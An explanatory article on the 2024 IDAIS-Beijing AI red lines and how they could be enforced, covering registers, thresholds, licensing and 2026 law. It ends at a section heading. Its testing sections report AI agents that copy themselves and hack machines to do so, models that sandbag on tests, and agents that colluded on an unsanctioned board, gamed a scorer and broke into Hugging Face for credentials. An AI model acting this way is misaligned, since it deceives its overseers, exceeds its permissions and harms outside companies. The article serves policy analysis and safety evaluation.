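# The IDAIS-Beijing 2024 roadmap for enforcing AI red lines

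## What did the 2024 Beijing statement propose?

In March 2024 some two dozen Chinese and Western scientists, policy scholars and company heads met in Beijing and signed a short declaration on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The declaration, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), lists five red lines, which are things that no AI system should do or be able to do. Its "Roadmap to Red Line Enforcement" describes in a few paragraphs how governments, AI companies and researchers could make sure that no system crosses them. The roadmap has three parts: governance, measurement and evaluation, and technical collaboration.

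IDAIS stands for the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings that began in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. The first was convened by the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, both Turing Award winners, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University, a former president of the Chinese search company Baidu. According to the organisers' page, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, the Safe AI Forum supports the series and takes no money from corporate AI labs. Beijing hosted the second meeting, followed by Venice, Shanghai and, in 2026, London, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

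The Safe AI Forum, then a project of the research non-profit FAR.AI, hosted the Beijing meeting on 10 and 11 March with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a Chinese research institute. According to the hosts' account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), on the first day the participants discussed research and possible regulation and agreed on the statement's text. The next day they took it to senior Chinese officials and chief executives, including Kai-Fu Lee of the AI company 01.AI. The hosts reported that the officials "expressed enthusiasm", but did not name them.

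AI Safety in China, the newsletter of the Chinese organisation Concordia AI, counted 24 signatories; the IDAIS page now lists 25. Besides the convenors, they include Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer; Xue Lan, who heads Tsinghua's institute for AI governance; the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield; Robert Trager, who directs Oxford's AI governance initiative; and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister. The signatories from Chinese industry include Zhang Peng, chief executive of Zhipu AI; Tian Tian, chief executive of RealAI; and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance. BAAI's chairman, director and founding chairman also signed. Nobody on the list gives a leading American or European AI developer as an affiliation, so the companies then building the most capable models had no part in the promise.

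The statement is not legally binding. People from Zhipu and ByteDance signed it, but AI Safety in China pointed out that neither company had committed to any concrete safety measure.

### The five red lines

A red line, in the sense used here, is a limit that is meant never to be crossed, whatever the benefit. The World Economic Forum (2025) distinguishes harmful uses of AI by people from harmful behaviour by the systems themselves, and the Beijing list has some of each:

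- No AI system should be able to copy or improve itself, or build others as able as itself, "without explicit human approval and assistance".
- No system should act to "unduly increase its power and influence".
- No system should substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
- No system should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial loss or comparable harm.
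- No system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about how likely, or how able, it is to cross the other four lines.

The statement's red lines differ in whether they prohibit what a system does or what it could do. The power-seeking line covers only conduct, so a system that could grab influence but never tries to does not cross it. The lines on replication, cyberattacks and deception are much stricter, because a system crosses them just by having the ability, even if nobody ever uses it. To enforce these three, a regulator would have to find out what a model can do before it does it. The other lines also depend on the deception line, since tests are worthless if a system can fool its testers.

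The meaning of these sentences depends heavily on "unduly", "substantially" and "serious", none of which the signatories quantified. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025), a paper on AI systems that do AI research, identifies a similar gap in the first red line, saying that the criteria for meaningful human approval "remain unclear". One of the signatories, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, soon criticized the list as a whole. In *Rethinking the Redlines Against AI Existential Risks*, Zeng, Guan and colleagues called it "somewhat ad hoc" because it lacked an underlying theory, though they granted that it was a first step. They proposed four red lines that cover the Beijing five and add a ban on helping anyone to surveil or manipulate whole populations without consent.

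### Governance: registers, audits and borders

The roadmap's first and most concrete proposal is that governments should "immediately" set up domestic registration for AI models and training runs above certain compute or capability thresholds. Compute here means the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. Developers can estimate it before training starts, but they can only measure capability once there is something to test. Such thresholds are meant to cover what are usually called frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early policy paper, reserves the term for models that could threaten public safety.

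The signatories gave no figure for either threshold. Nor did they list what a developer must report, or to which authority.

Registration is easy to confuse with licensing. Under registration, a developer must notify a government of a model or training run and provide set details about it, but may then go ahead without waiting for approval, as licensing would require. *Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition* (2024), a law article that opposes licensing, describes it as a system in which a product is unlawful until its provider proves otherwise.

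*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024), which Hadfield co-authored, later proposed a register in the plain sense. Developers would report a model's size, training compute, data, security and test results before releasing it to the public, but they would not need a licence or have to meet mandatory standards. A single law can require both registration and licensing, though. McKernon and colleagues cite the European Union's chemicals regulation, REACH, under which suppliers register every substance they make or import above one tonne a year but need special authorisation for substances of high concern.

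Licensing requires far more of a state. According to Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, it requires a dedicated agency and either eligibility criteria or standards for testing products before sale, all of which would take months if not years to establish. Stanford HAI adds that licensing may favour big companies that can afford the process, and that many of these worries apply to registration too.

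The Beijing clause falls somewhere between the two regimes. Registration should give governments "levers to stem distribution and operation of dangerous models", which is more than a database provides, but a registered developer does not have to wait for approval. However, a later clause puts the burden of proof on developers, and requiring them to prove first that a model is safe in effect makes them ask for permission. The signatories never said which regime they had in mind.

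Next, national regulators "ought to adopt globally aligned requirements" against crossing the red lines. This leaves open who writes the requirements. In an interview that month, summarised by AI Safety in China, Xue Lan hinted that he favoured worldwide rules for the worst dangers, modelled on civil aviation safety, with ordinary social risks left to each country.

The market-access clause is the most unusual. Each country would write its own rules, an international audit would check them against the global standard, and the country's access to global markets would depend on the result. Because the audit would examine a country's regulations rather than a company's models, it would put only indirect pressure on developers. It would work only if their own government feared exclusion enough to pass laws and then enforced them. The signatories thought this would mean "effectively preventing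 development and deployment" of systems that breach the red lines. That seems optimistic, since the clause doesn't name an auditor or specify whether countries would lose access to markets for AI services, chips or goods in general. Other governments would also have to enforce the exclusion, which would do them some harm too.

Under the last governance clause, states should keep "the most dangerous technologies" from spreading while giving everyone broad access to the benefits of AI, through multilateral institutions and agreements with enforcement mechanisms. These aims conflict in the case of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, because publishing one spreads both the benefits and the danger. The roadmap has no rule for that case and doesn't list which technologies count as the most dangerous.

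### Tests, proof and money

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. The signatories wanted methods for making each red line testable, and wanted them before there was "a meaningful risk" of a system crossing one. They also asked for investment in red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, and in automated evaluation under human oversight, so that testing could keep pace with development. This work would fall to researchers, developers and whoever funds them. The clause uses "we" and does not assign anyone to judge when the risk has become meaningful, which makes the deadline hard to apply.

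The statement also puts the burden of proof on developers, who should "convincingly demonstrate" that their systems will not cross the lines. Its examples of how to do so are "rigorous empirical evaluations, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs", which differ in strength. An empirical evaluation shows what happened in the cases that the testers tried. A quantitative guarantee would put a ceiling on the probability of failure, and a proof would cover every case within its assumptions. Because the list is joined by "or", a developer could offer only an empirical evaluation, the weakest of the three. The signatories did not specify who must be convinced or to what standard. DailyAI's *Western, Chinese scientists draw AI development ‘red lines’* quoted Bengio as saying at the time that "Science doesn't know how to make sure" that such future systems are safe. If he was right, a strict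 reading of the clause would have stopped the most advanced systems.

According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), the international debate on red lines still puts the burden on developers to show, before a model reaches the market, that it lacks a given dangerous capability.

Technical collaboration is the mildest part of the roadmap. It consists of visiting researcher programmes, conferences and workshops, for which the scientific community would be responsible, but the roadmap gives no host or funding amount. This part also calls for AI developers and government funders to spend at least one third of their AI research and development budgets on safety. The roadmap does not define safety spending, so a company could choose whether to count work that also improves its product, such as training a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests.

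Zhang Hongjiang and Ya-Qin Zhang had both signed the one-third demand twice, but each asked for less when speaking for himself. Zhang Hongjiang, BAAI's founding chairman, told a roundtable that month that he supported spending at least 10 or 15 percent on safety. He compared AI with nuclear plant equipment, whose makers, he said, spend 95 percent of their R&D on safety. AI Safety in China, which reported the remark, noted that Ya-Qin Zhang's public figure also fell short of a third.

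### What changed after Oxford

The signatories had already agreed to much of the Beijing roadmap in the Oxford statement, which they signed at Ditchley Park. That statement, printed in full in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), was tougher in several places.

| | Oxford, October 2023 | Beijing, March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
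| Registration | Creation, sale or use of models above a capability threshold, including open-source copies and derivatives | Models and training runs above a compute or capability threshold |
| Audit | Independent third parties check developers' information security and model safety | An international audit checks countries' regulations |
| Red lines | A call to define them | Five, listed |
| If a system crosses one | Immediate termination, including all copies | "Levers" to stem distribution and operation |
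| Burden of proof | Developers satisfy regulators before deployment and, for the most advanced models, during training | Developers "convincingly demonstrate" safety, with mathematical proof as one option |
| Market access | No condition | Depends on the audit |
| Safety spending | One third | One third |

Two of Oxford's demands, the coverage of open-source copies and the mandatory shutdown, are missing from the Beijing text. So is the third-party audit of developers: the word "audit" survives, but its object has moved from the company to the state. The regulator has also dropped out of the burden of proof. In the English version of the Oxford statement developers had to show "to regulators' satisfaction" that their systems would not cross the lines, and the Chinese version is blunter, with developers proving this in order to obtain the regulators' approval. That is licensing in all but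 name. Russell said as much in the Oxford press release, where his view of developers who cannot demonstrate safety was that "they cannot build or deploy their systems. Full stop." (The Venice statement, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, later brought domestic authorities back in as the audience for the proof.)

It is unclear why the open-source clause was dropped. Xue Lan and Zhang Hongjiang both spoke in favor of open-source development the month they signed the Beijing text, and part of Zhang's argument was that outsiders can inspect open systems more easily. The signatories may therefore have found it hard to agree on a clause that put every copy on a government register.

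### Reception in March 2024

Press coverage focused on the signatures and the red lines, with little on the roadmap. The Financial Times' *Chinese and western scientists identify ‘red lines’ on AI risks* described the presence of Chinese officials as a sign of "tacit official endorsement" and quoted Bengio as saying that governments around the world should impose the lines. Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’* (2024) quoted Toby Ord, an Oxford researcher and signatory, as finding "remarkable agreement" on AI safety among the participants. His account is no doubt accurate, but people who accept an invitation to a meeting on AI safety are not representative of their countries or industries.

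AI Safety in China suggested that the consensus could give governments a basis for agreeing on red lines and on tests for them. It also found the signatures of Zhipu's Zhang Peng and ByteDance's Li Hang notable because neither had voiced major concern about such risks before.

The same issue of the newsletter covered a draft national AI law that a group of Chinese legal scholars had published on 16 March, five days after the meeting. The draft would require "critical AI systems", including foundation models above an unspecified scale of compute, parameters or usage, to be registered with the government and tested every year. It would exempt free, open-source models entirely.

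## Can registration keep dangerous AI models out of use?

A duty to report is enough to give governments the "visibility into the most advanced AI" that IDAIS wanted from registration. The measures against dangerous models also require the power to block a company's actions.

Because the Beijing clause covers training runs, a developer would have to register before there was a model to inspect. If the estimated compute for a planned run exceeded the threshold, the developer would report who was training what, where and on how much hardware. After training, it would add information that wasn't available earlier, chiefly test results, and describe how it protects the weights (the trained parameters) from theft. It would file again before release and after any major retraining. The signatories didn't spell out these steps, but registering training runs requires some early filing. Early filing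 matters because companies use their best models internally before releasing them. A register that began at release would miss a system that helped to build its own successor inside the lab, which is the subject of the first red line.

If an authority can order companies to withdraw any registered model it considers dangerous, a company could still launch without asking, but it would risk having to switch the product off a week later, when customers already depend on it. Most companies would rather get an assurance from the authority first. The stronger and less predictable the authority's power to stop a model, the less it matters that registered developers don't have to wait for approval.

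In July 2023, before the Beijing meeting, Gillian Hadfield (later one of its signatories), Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and the publisher Tim O'Reilly proposed a national registry for large AI models, mainly so that officials would know which models existed. *Frontier AI Regulation*, by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, appeared the same month and went further. It combined registration with safety standards and a regulator to enforce them, and discussed licences for deploying frontier models and perhaps for developing them.

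Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, had already asked the US Senate for a licensing agency in May 2023. In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied that falling costs would put capable models within reach of people who would ignore a licence, and that licensing would concentrate the market in a few firms. Their point about costs is a serious problem for any register that relies on compute.

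### Why a compute threshold goes stale

The usual approximation for training compute is:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of one. For each token in training, a model performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to calculate adjustments to its parameters. Some models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those active parameters count. Training a model with 300 billion active parameters on 30 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × (3 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 5.4 × 10^25 operations (FLOP). That is more than five times the European Union's threshold of 10^25, but only about half the 10^26 reporting threshold in President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump rescinded in January 2025.

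As training methods improve, however, a fixed compute threshold stops covering models of the same ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency grows about sixfold a year. At that rate, a level of ability that takes 10^26 FLOP to reach now would fall below even the European threshold in about fifteen months, and would take only about 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP after two years. To keep covering that level, a regulator would have to cut its threshold by five sixths every year, and each cut would extend the rules to more universities and small companies.

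According to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of its Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) wrote that this figure includes the later stages of training and called the news very bad for agreements that rely on monitoring compute.

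Vladimir Nesov replied to backslashN that "most" does not rule out Anthropic's largest models having used more. Nesov also estimated roughly that if the company's Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and methods found since then are three times as efficient, a newcomer would still need 10^26 FLOP to match it. Those inputs are guesses, but the reasoning is sound. A threshold can cover the first developer to reach a dangerous ability but not those who reach it a year or two later.

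Compute is also an imperfect measure of a model's capability. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that the older way of improving models suited regulators, because better models needed more chips and energy, which governments could track. Most of the improvement came from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers have since gained a great deal from reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards a model for solving problems. LawAI, a legal research institute, still recommends using compute as an "initial filter", alongside tests of capability.

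### Can a law measure ability directly?

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers measure progress by perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts text it has not seen. The logarithm of perplexity, also called pretraining loss, is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Lower values mean better predictions. Unlike compute, loss reflects improvements in training methods.

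Under OpenAI's plan, as quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), developers would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross one until they had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. Pachocki expected new "transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7, but did not know what they would be. OpenAI's models are also approaching such limits faster. Using OpenAI's data, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026.

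Anthropic's chief science officer replied within two weeks. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the data but objected that loss leaves out reinforcement learning altogether. Kaplan set OpenAI's losses beside scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists the approximate figures:

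| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, yet o1 scores 15.5 points higher. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan also worried that companies could change their models' measured loss through their choice of training methods and test formats, and that a cap would push them towards heavier reinforcement learning, which may be less safe. Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a naive comparison would put them closer to any fixed limit, Davidmanheim notes.

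The index is a better guide than compute to what a finished model can do, but it would be a poor trigger for regulation on its own. Epoch AI, the research group that created the original index, scores o3 at 147, with a 90 percent interval of roughly 145 to 148.5, while Anthropic's version scores it at 149. A legal threshold of 148 would therefore cover o3 only if the regulator used Anthropic's version. The index also measures general ability, which is not the same as the ability to build a weapon or evade control. Faisal reports that Kaplan would for this reason add two other checks: how well a model can evade the monitoring meant to catch it, and how far AI is accelerating the work of AI researchers. All of these measurements require at least some training first, so a government that wants to know about a training run in advance has to rely on compute.

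### What the law required by December 2026

No major jurisdiction had adopted the Beijing register as written. The nearest equivalent was the EU's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk". The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold, using criteria that include capability. Providers need no approval to launch a model, but the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall it.

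| Rule | Trigger | Main duty | Approval before release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP, or designation | Notify the Commission; assess and reduce risks | No |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP; further duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish safety information; report serious incidents | No |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | 10^26 FLOP, for large developers | Publish safety information; report incidents within 72 hours | No |
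| China's filing system | A public service that could sway opinion or mobilise people | File the algorithm; pass a security assessment | Yes, in practice |

The two American state laws are mainly meant to make developers disclose what they are doing. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei calls them transparency legislation, and Anthropic, which he runs, supported both. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below the laws' threshold.

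China's system is older and much stricter, though it was not designed to find dangerous capabilities. It applies to services that could influence the public, regardless of the compute behind them, and the review covers the model's output. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, argues that Beijing turned a registration process into a licensing regime, with a veto over which AI products its citizens can use. Compliance Week calls the process "intrusive" but notes that its requirements are public, so companies can plan for them. Extending the review to dangerous capabilities would require new standards for what triggers it and what evidence to file, but no new legal theory.

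### How a voluntary American scheme hardened

In the United States, a voluntary scheme began working much like a licence in less than a month. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company withheld it from the public. According to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), by May the White House was preparing to become a gatekeeper for the most powerful models, fifteen months after Trump set out to free AI from government constraints.

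On 2 June the president signed Executive Order 14409. Reddy explains in *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that the order told the national security agencies to build a classified benchmark of cyber capability, and then a framework through which developers could ask whether an unreleased model qualified. Participating companies would give the government access up to 30 days before other trusted partners; an earlier draft had allowed 90. The order expressly disclaimed any mandatory licensing. Just Security, a legal journal, argued that the president could not have imposed licensing without a statute, and that courts would quickly block the attempt.

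Export law has been enough to take AI models out of use, at least temporarily. Anthropic released Fable 5, a Mythos-class model for general use, on 9 June. Three days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Fable and Mythos, and Anthropic had to take them offline. According to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, the stated grounds were concern over technologies essential to national security and a dispute about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Conner (2026) reports in *The Many Open Questions* that Anthropic restored the models on 1 July.

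Next, on 26 June, OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, at the government's request, and shared their names with officials. RANE (2026), a risk intelligence firm, quotes the company as saying that it did not want such a process to become "the long-term default". The administration cleared a broad launch in July. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Conner, infers that OpenAI had taken note of what happened to Anthropic. OpenAI said it cooperated because that was the best route to wider access. Both explanations can be true, and in either case OpenAI waited for permission to release a finished product broadly, though no statute required it.

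The administration reportedly completed the framework in early August but did not publish it. In mid-October, Conner still could not establish which models it covered. On 29 September, six companies had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes as a set of voluntary safety commitments.

### Who should be able to stop a model?

Amodei, whose company would need a licence, makes the fullest recent case for licensing. He concedes that regulators often lack the information to regulate well, and says that this justified asking only for transparency in 2023 and 2024. Now that models like Mythos have shown concrete dangers, he wants something closer to the US Federal Aviation Administration's control of aircraft. Qualified third parties would test models above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons,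 loss of control, and automated research that accelerates the other three. The government could block or reverse a release based on those tests.

In November, Amodei (2026) named five elements for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators embedded in companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI improving itself without people), and pacing of the frontier as a whole. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei wants federal law to be mainly a floor that states can exceed, and he doesn't want compliance to shield a company from lawsuits. Democrats take over both chambers of Congress in January 2027, which Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects to improve the prospects for a law.

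Suspicion is reasonable when a market leader asks for regulation. Expensive tests are easiest for companies that already employ testers, and a young rival may run out of money while it waits. The usual reply is that a high threshold spares small firms, which is fair for now, since the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) counts only about five frontier labs. That reply gets weaker as training becomes cheaper, because a threshold low enough to keep catching dangerous models will also catch small companies. A capability trigger would help, provided the government paid for the first round of tests.

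The stronger objection is that officials could abuse their power. The James Madison Institute points out that a government able to cut off a company's revenue can extract concessions unrelated to safety. The Center for American Progress, on the political left, similarly fears that officials could secretly give one party's campaign early access to a model and deny it to the other. It accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But the Defense Department had been fighting Anthropic in court since February, and without published criteria, outsiders cannot tell whether such a decision was motivated by safety or hostility.

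Neither critic has shown that no one should have this power. The Center for American Progress would let Congress authorise temporary restrictions, with mandatory disclosure, judicial review and a possible congressional override. Amodei would limit the power to his four risks and add protections against favouritism. These safeguards would make abuse harder. Publishing the rules would help most, though some cyber tests may have to stay secret so that developers cannot train for them.

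A weaker regime would require tests but let companies launch whatever the result. The Institute for Security and Technology examined such a proposal, under which the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would evaluate each model before release but could not block a launch. A company could also go ahead if the evaluation ran past its deadline, so an understaffed center would let models through before it finished evaluating them. This arrangement avoids most of the danger of political abuse, but it gives up the power to keep a dangerous model out of use.

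### Models that nobody can recall

The June order against Anthropic worked because the weights were on computers that the company controlled, so customers lost the models when Anthropic closed access. If it had published the weights, people around the world would have had their own copies, and an order to the developer would not have affected those copies. A regulator could make websites remove the files, but it could not find every private copy. Users can also retrain an open-weight model to remove its refusals and share the altered version.

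To prevent harm from these models, an authority has to decide before publication whether to allow their release. If it only registers releases, it will learn about them when it can no longer stop them. This is a reason to license the most dangerous open-weight models, even in a country that leaves other AI products unregulated. But licensing also has a real drawback, since outsiders use open weights to inspect models, adapt them and avoid depending on a few suppliers.

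China seems to be moving towards such a split. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, report that under the emerging approach developers could release basic capabilities freely, frontier capabilities would face a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay in the country. Open weights help Chinese companies make up for a shortage of computing power, so Beijing has more reason than most governments to protect open release and little interest in a blanket ban. But a review in one country doesn't protect against weights published in another, and the efficiency gains that undermine compute thresholds will also let more developers build such models from scratch.

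## How can anyone tell whether a red line has been crossed?

Nobody can test whether an AI system has crossed the Beijing red lines as written, because the statement leaves out the test design and at least one number that each line needs.

| Red line | What a test has to establish | What needs a number first |
|---|---|---|
| Replication and self-improvement | Whether the system finishes the job when told to try, with no human help | How often it must succeed, and how much help counts as "assistance" |
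| Cyberattacks | Whether it can break into realistic, defended targets by itself | The loss that counts as "serious" |
| Deception | Whether testers' beliefs about the system are wrong because of what it did | How often it must fool them to do so "consistently" |
| Weapons | How much better people do with the system than without it | How large a gain is "substantial", and for whom |
| Power seeking | What the system does when it could gain access or resources it doesn't need | How much is "undue" |

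The World Economic Forum wants a red line to be "well-defined and measurable". That was still a goal in 2025. According to The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026), participants in that year's Athens Roundtable, a policy conference, met behind closed doors to look for ways to set measurable thresholds.

Testers first have to deal with deception. A model that recognises a hacking test can fail it on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, so testers can't conclude from a low score alone that the model is unable to hack. A high score is more reliable, because a model cannot easily fake an ability it lacks. Testers can therefore have solid evidence that a deceptive system has crossed a line, but they can rely on evidence that a system hasn't crossed one only as far as they have reason to trust the system.

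### Copying itself

Replication has the longest record of measurements. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) gave two open-weight models software for running commands and told each to "replicate yourself as a running instance on the local device". Meta's Llama 3.1 70B produced a working copy in 5 of 10 trials and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B in 9 of 10. Ten trials give only a rough success rate (the 95 percent interval for Llama runs from about 19 to 81 percent), but even one success shows that a model can copy itself.

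OpenAI and Google had reported the lowest level of replication risk for their own, stronger models. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), the follow-up paper from the same Fudan University project, suggests the results differed because earlier evaluations scored separate subtasks, while the Fudan researchers ran the whole job from start to finish. They had also improved the software around the model so that the model planned further ahead. But their version of the job was fairly easy, since the model's files were already on a machine it controlled.

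Whether these models crossed the Beijing line depends on the phrase "without explicit human approval and assistance". The researchers told the models to copy themselves, which is a kind of approval, but gave no assistance. Every capability test has this problem, because testers have to ask the model to try. The sensible reading is that a model that can copy itself unaided when told to can also do so without approval, unless a technical barrier prevents it.

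In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute released RepliBench, which splits replication into obtaining resources, getting the model's weights out of the developer's systems, installing them on a computer and staying in operation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then a leading Anthropic model, had a success rate above 50 percent on 15 of the 20 families of tasks when allowed ten attempts at each task. The benchmark tested these skills separately, not together in one run.

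Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested hacking and self-replication together in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. Their agents (AI models that use tools to carry out tasks with little supervision) had to break into another machine and leave a working model there. The table gives the results for closed models, excluding runs in which the model refused.

| Model | Released | Successful runs |
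|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 6 of 37 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0 of 47 |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0 of 85 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 12 of 36 (33%) |

The closed models copied the weights of an open model because they had no access to their own. A small open-weight model, Qwen3.6-27B, copied itself in 33 percent of runs. In a separate demonstration, it spread through a chain of four machines on three continents in under three hours after a single instruction. The targets were deliberately weak, each with one simple flaw and no other defences, so the rates would be lower against a well-run company.

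The success rate also depends on how refusals are counted. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of its 82 runs, and its success rate is 33 percent if those runs are excluded but 15 percent if they count as failures. Excluding them is right for a red line about ability, because someone may find a way around the refusals. A regulator who cares about what the public can get the product to do might prefer the lower figure.

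While these scores rose, the leading companies relaxed their own rules on replication. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic removed replication from the list of capabilities that trigger its stricter safeguards, and that OpenAI moved it to a research category, where it no longer delays a release.

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese state-backed institute, still tests for self-replication. Its risk framework sets yellow lines as early warnings and red lines at intolerable risk. A developer should strengthen safeguards and control the release of a model that crosses a yellow line, and suspend development or deployment of one that crosses a red line. In the laboratory's first results, from July 2025, no model had crossed a red line. One experiment in its later report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), puts an agent in charge of an online service whose running copies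 keep getting shut down. The testers record whether the agent notices, decides to counteract the loss, makes new copies and restores the service correctly, and how often it makes too many copies. Many agents that can copy themselves respond badly under this pressure, which a single pass-or-fail score would not show.

### Improving itself

The same red line covers AI that improves itself or builds a successor. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates how often the company's agents complete research tasks without human intervention. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimate rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent. OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have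 changed which tasks they give the agents, so the increase may not purely reflect a gain in ability.

The agents completed those tasks with approval, because a researcher assigned the work, but without assistance. They still fell well short of improving an AI system by themselves. At a success rate of 35 percent, a project of five such tasks in a row would succeed without help about once in 190 attempts, assuming that the outcomes are independent and nobody retries. But agents can retry, and the success rate nearly tripled in seven months. The rate also varies by task. OpenAI estimated it at 79 percent for monitoring training runs and 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users.

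Setting a limit on AI self-improvement is harder than setting one on replication, because companies want this ability and are paying for it. If human "assistance" includes choosing the research question, current agents are within the red line. If it means only help with carrying out the work, they have crossed it for a growing share of that work.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, while OpenAI was evaluating its agents' hacking skills, some of them attacked a real company, Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. Two staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from the safety group Redwood Research investigated and reported their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026), one of the three, writes that about 1,200 agents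 in separate test environments used an unsanctioned message board to help each other cheat, and that 700 joined the attack. Their most common reason was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it.

The attack was plainly autonomous. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes it as driven "end to end" by an AI agent system, and OpenAI had not told the agents to attack the company. The harm is less clear. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports Hugging Face's finding that the agents accessed five customer datasets and affected no other customer-facing models, datasets or applications. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had found four more services its agents breached, and that the incident was costing OpenAI millions. But that cost came largely from a public relations crisis, so it is a poor measure of the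 harm the attack caused.

On the known facts, the attack probably did not cause "serious financial losses or equivalent harm", but the red line is about what a system is able to do. Agents that can get into a technology company's production systems to improve a test score could probably do expensive damage if they tried. In April, the UK AI Security Institute had also found that GPT-5.5 could complete a simulated attack on a corporate network in 32 steps, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. Together, these findings are strong evidence that AI systems had crossed the cyber line by mid-2026, though a sceptic could fairly reply that reading a few datasets is much less serious than crippling a business.

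A breach of the power-seeking line is easier to identify. Some agents sought credentials and deeper access to another company's systems without authorisation. That is an undue increase in power by any ordinary definition, and recognising it doesn't require estimating a loss.

Most of the activity came from an internal OpenAI model, so tests that begin just before release would have come too late.

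### Help with weapons

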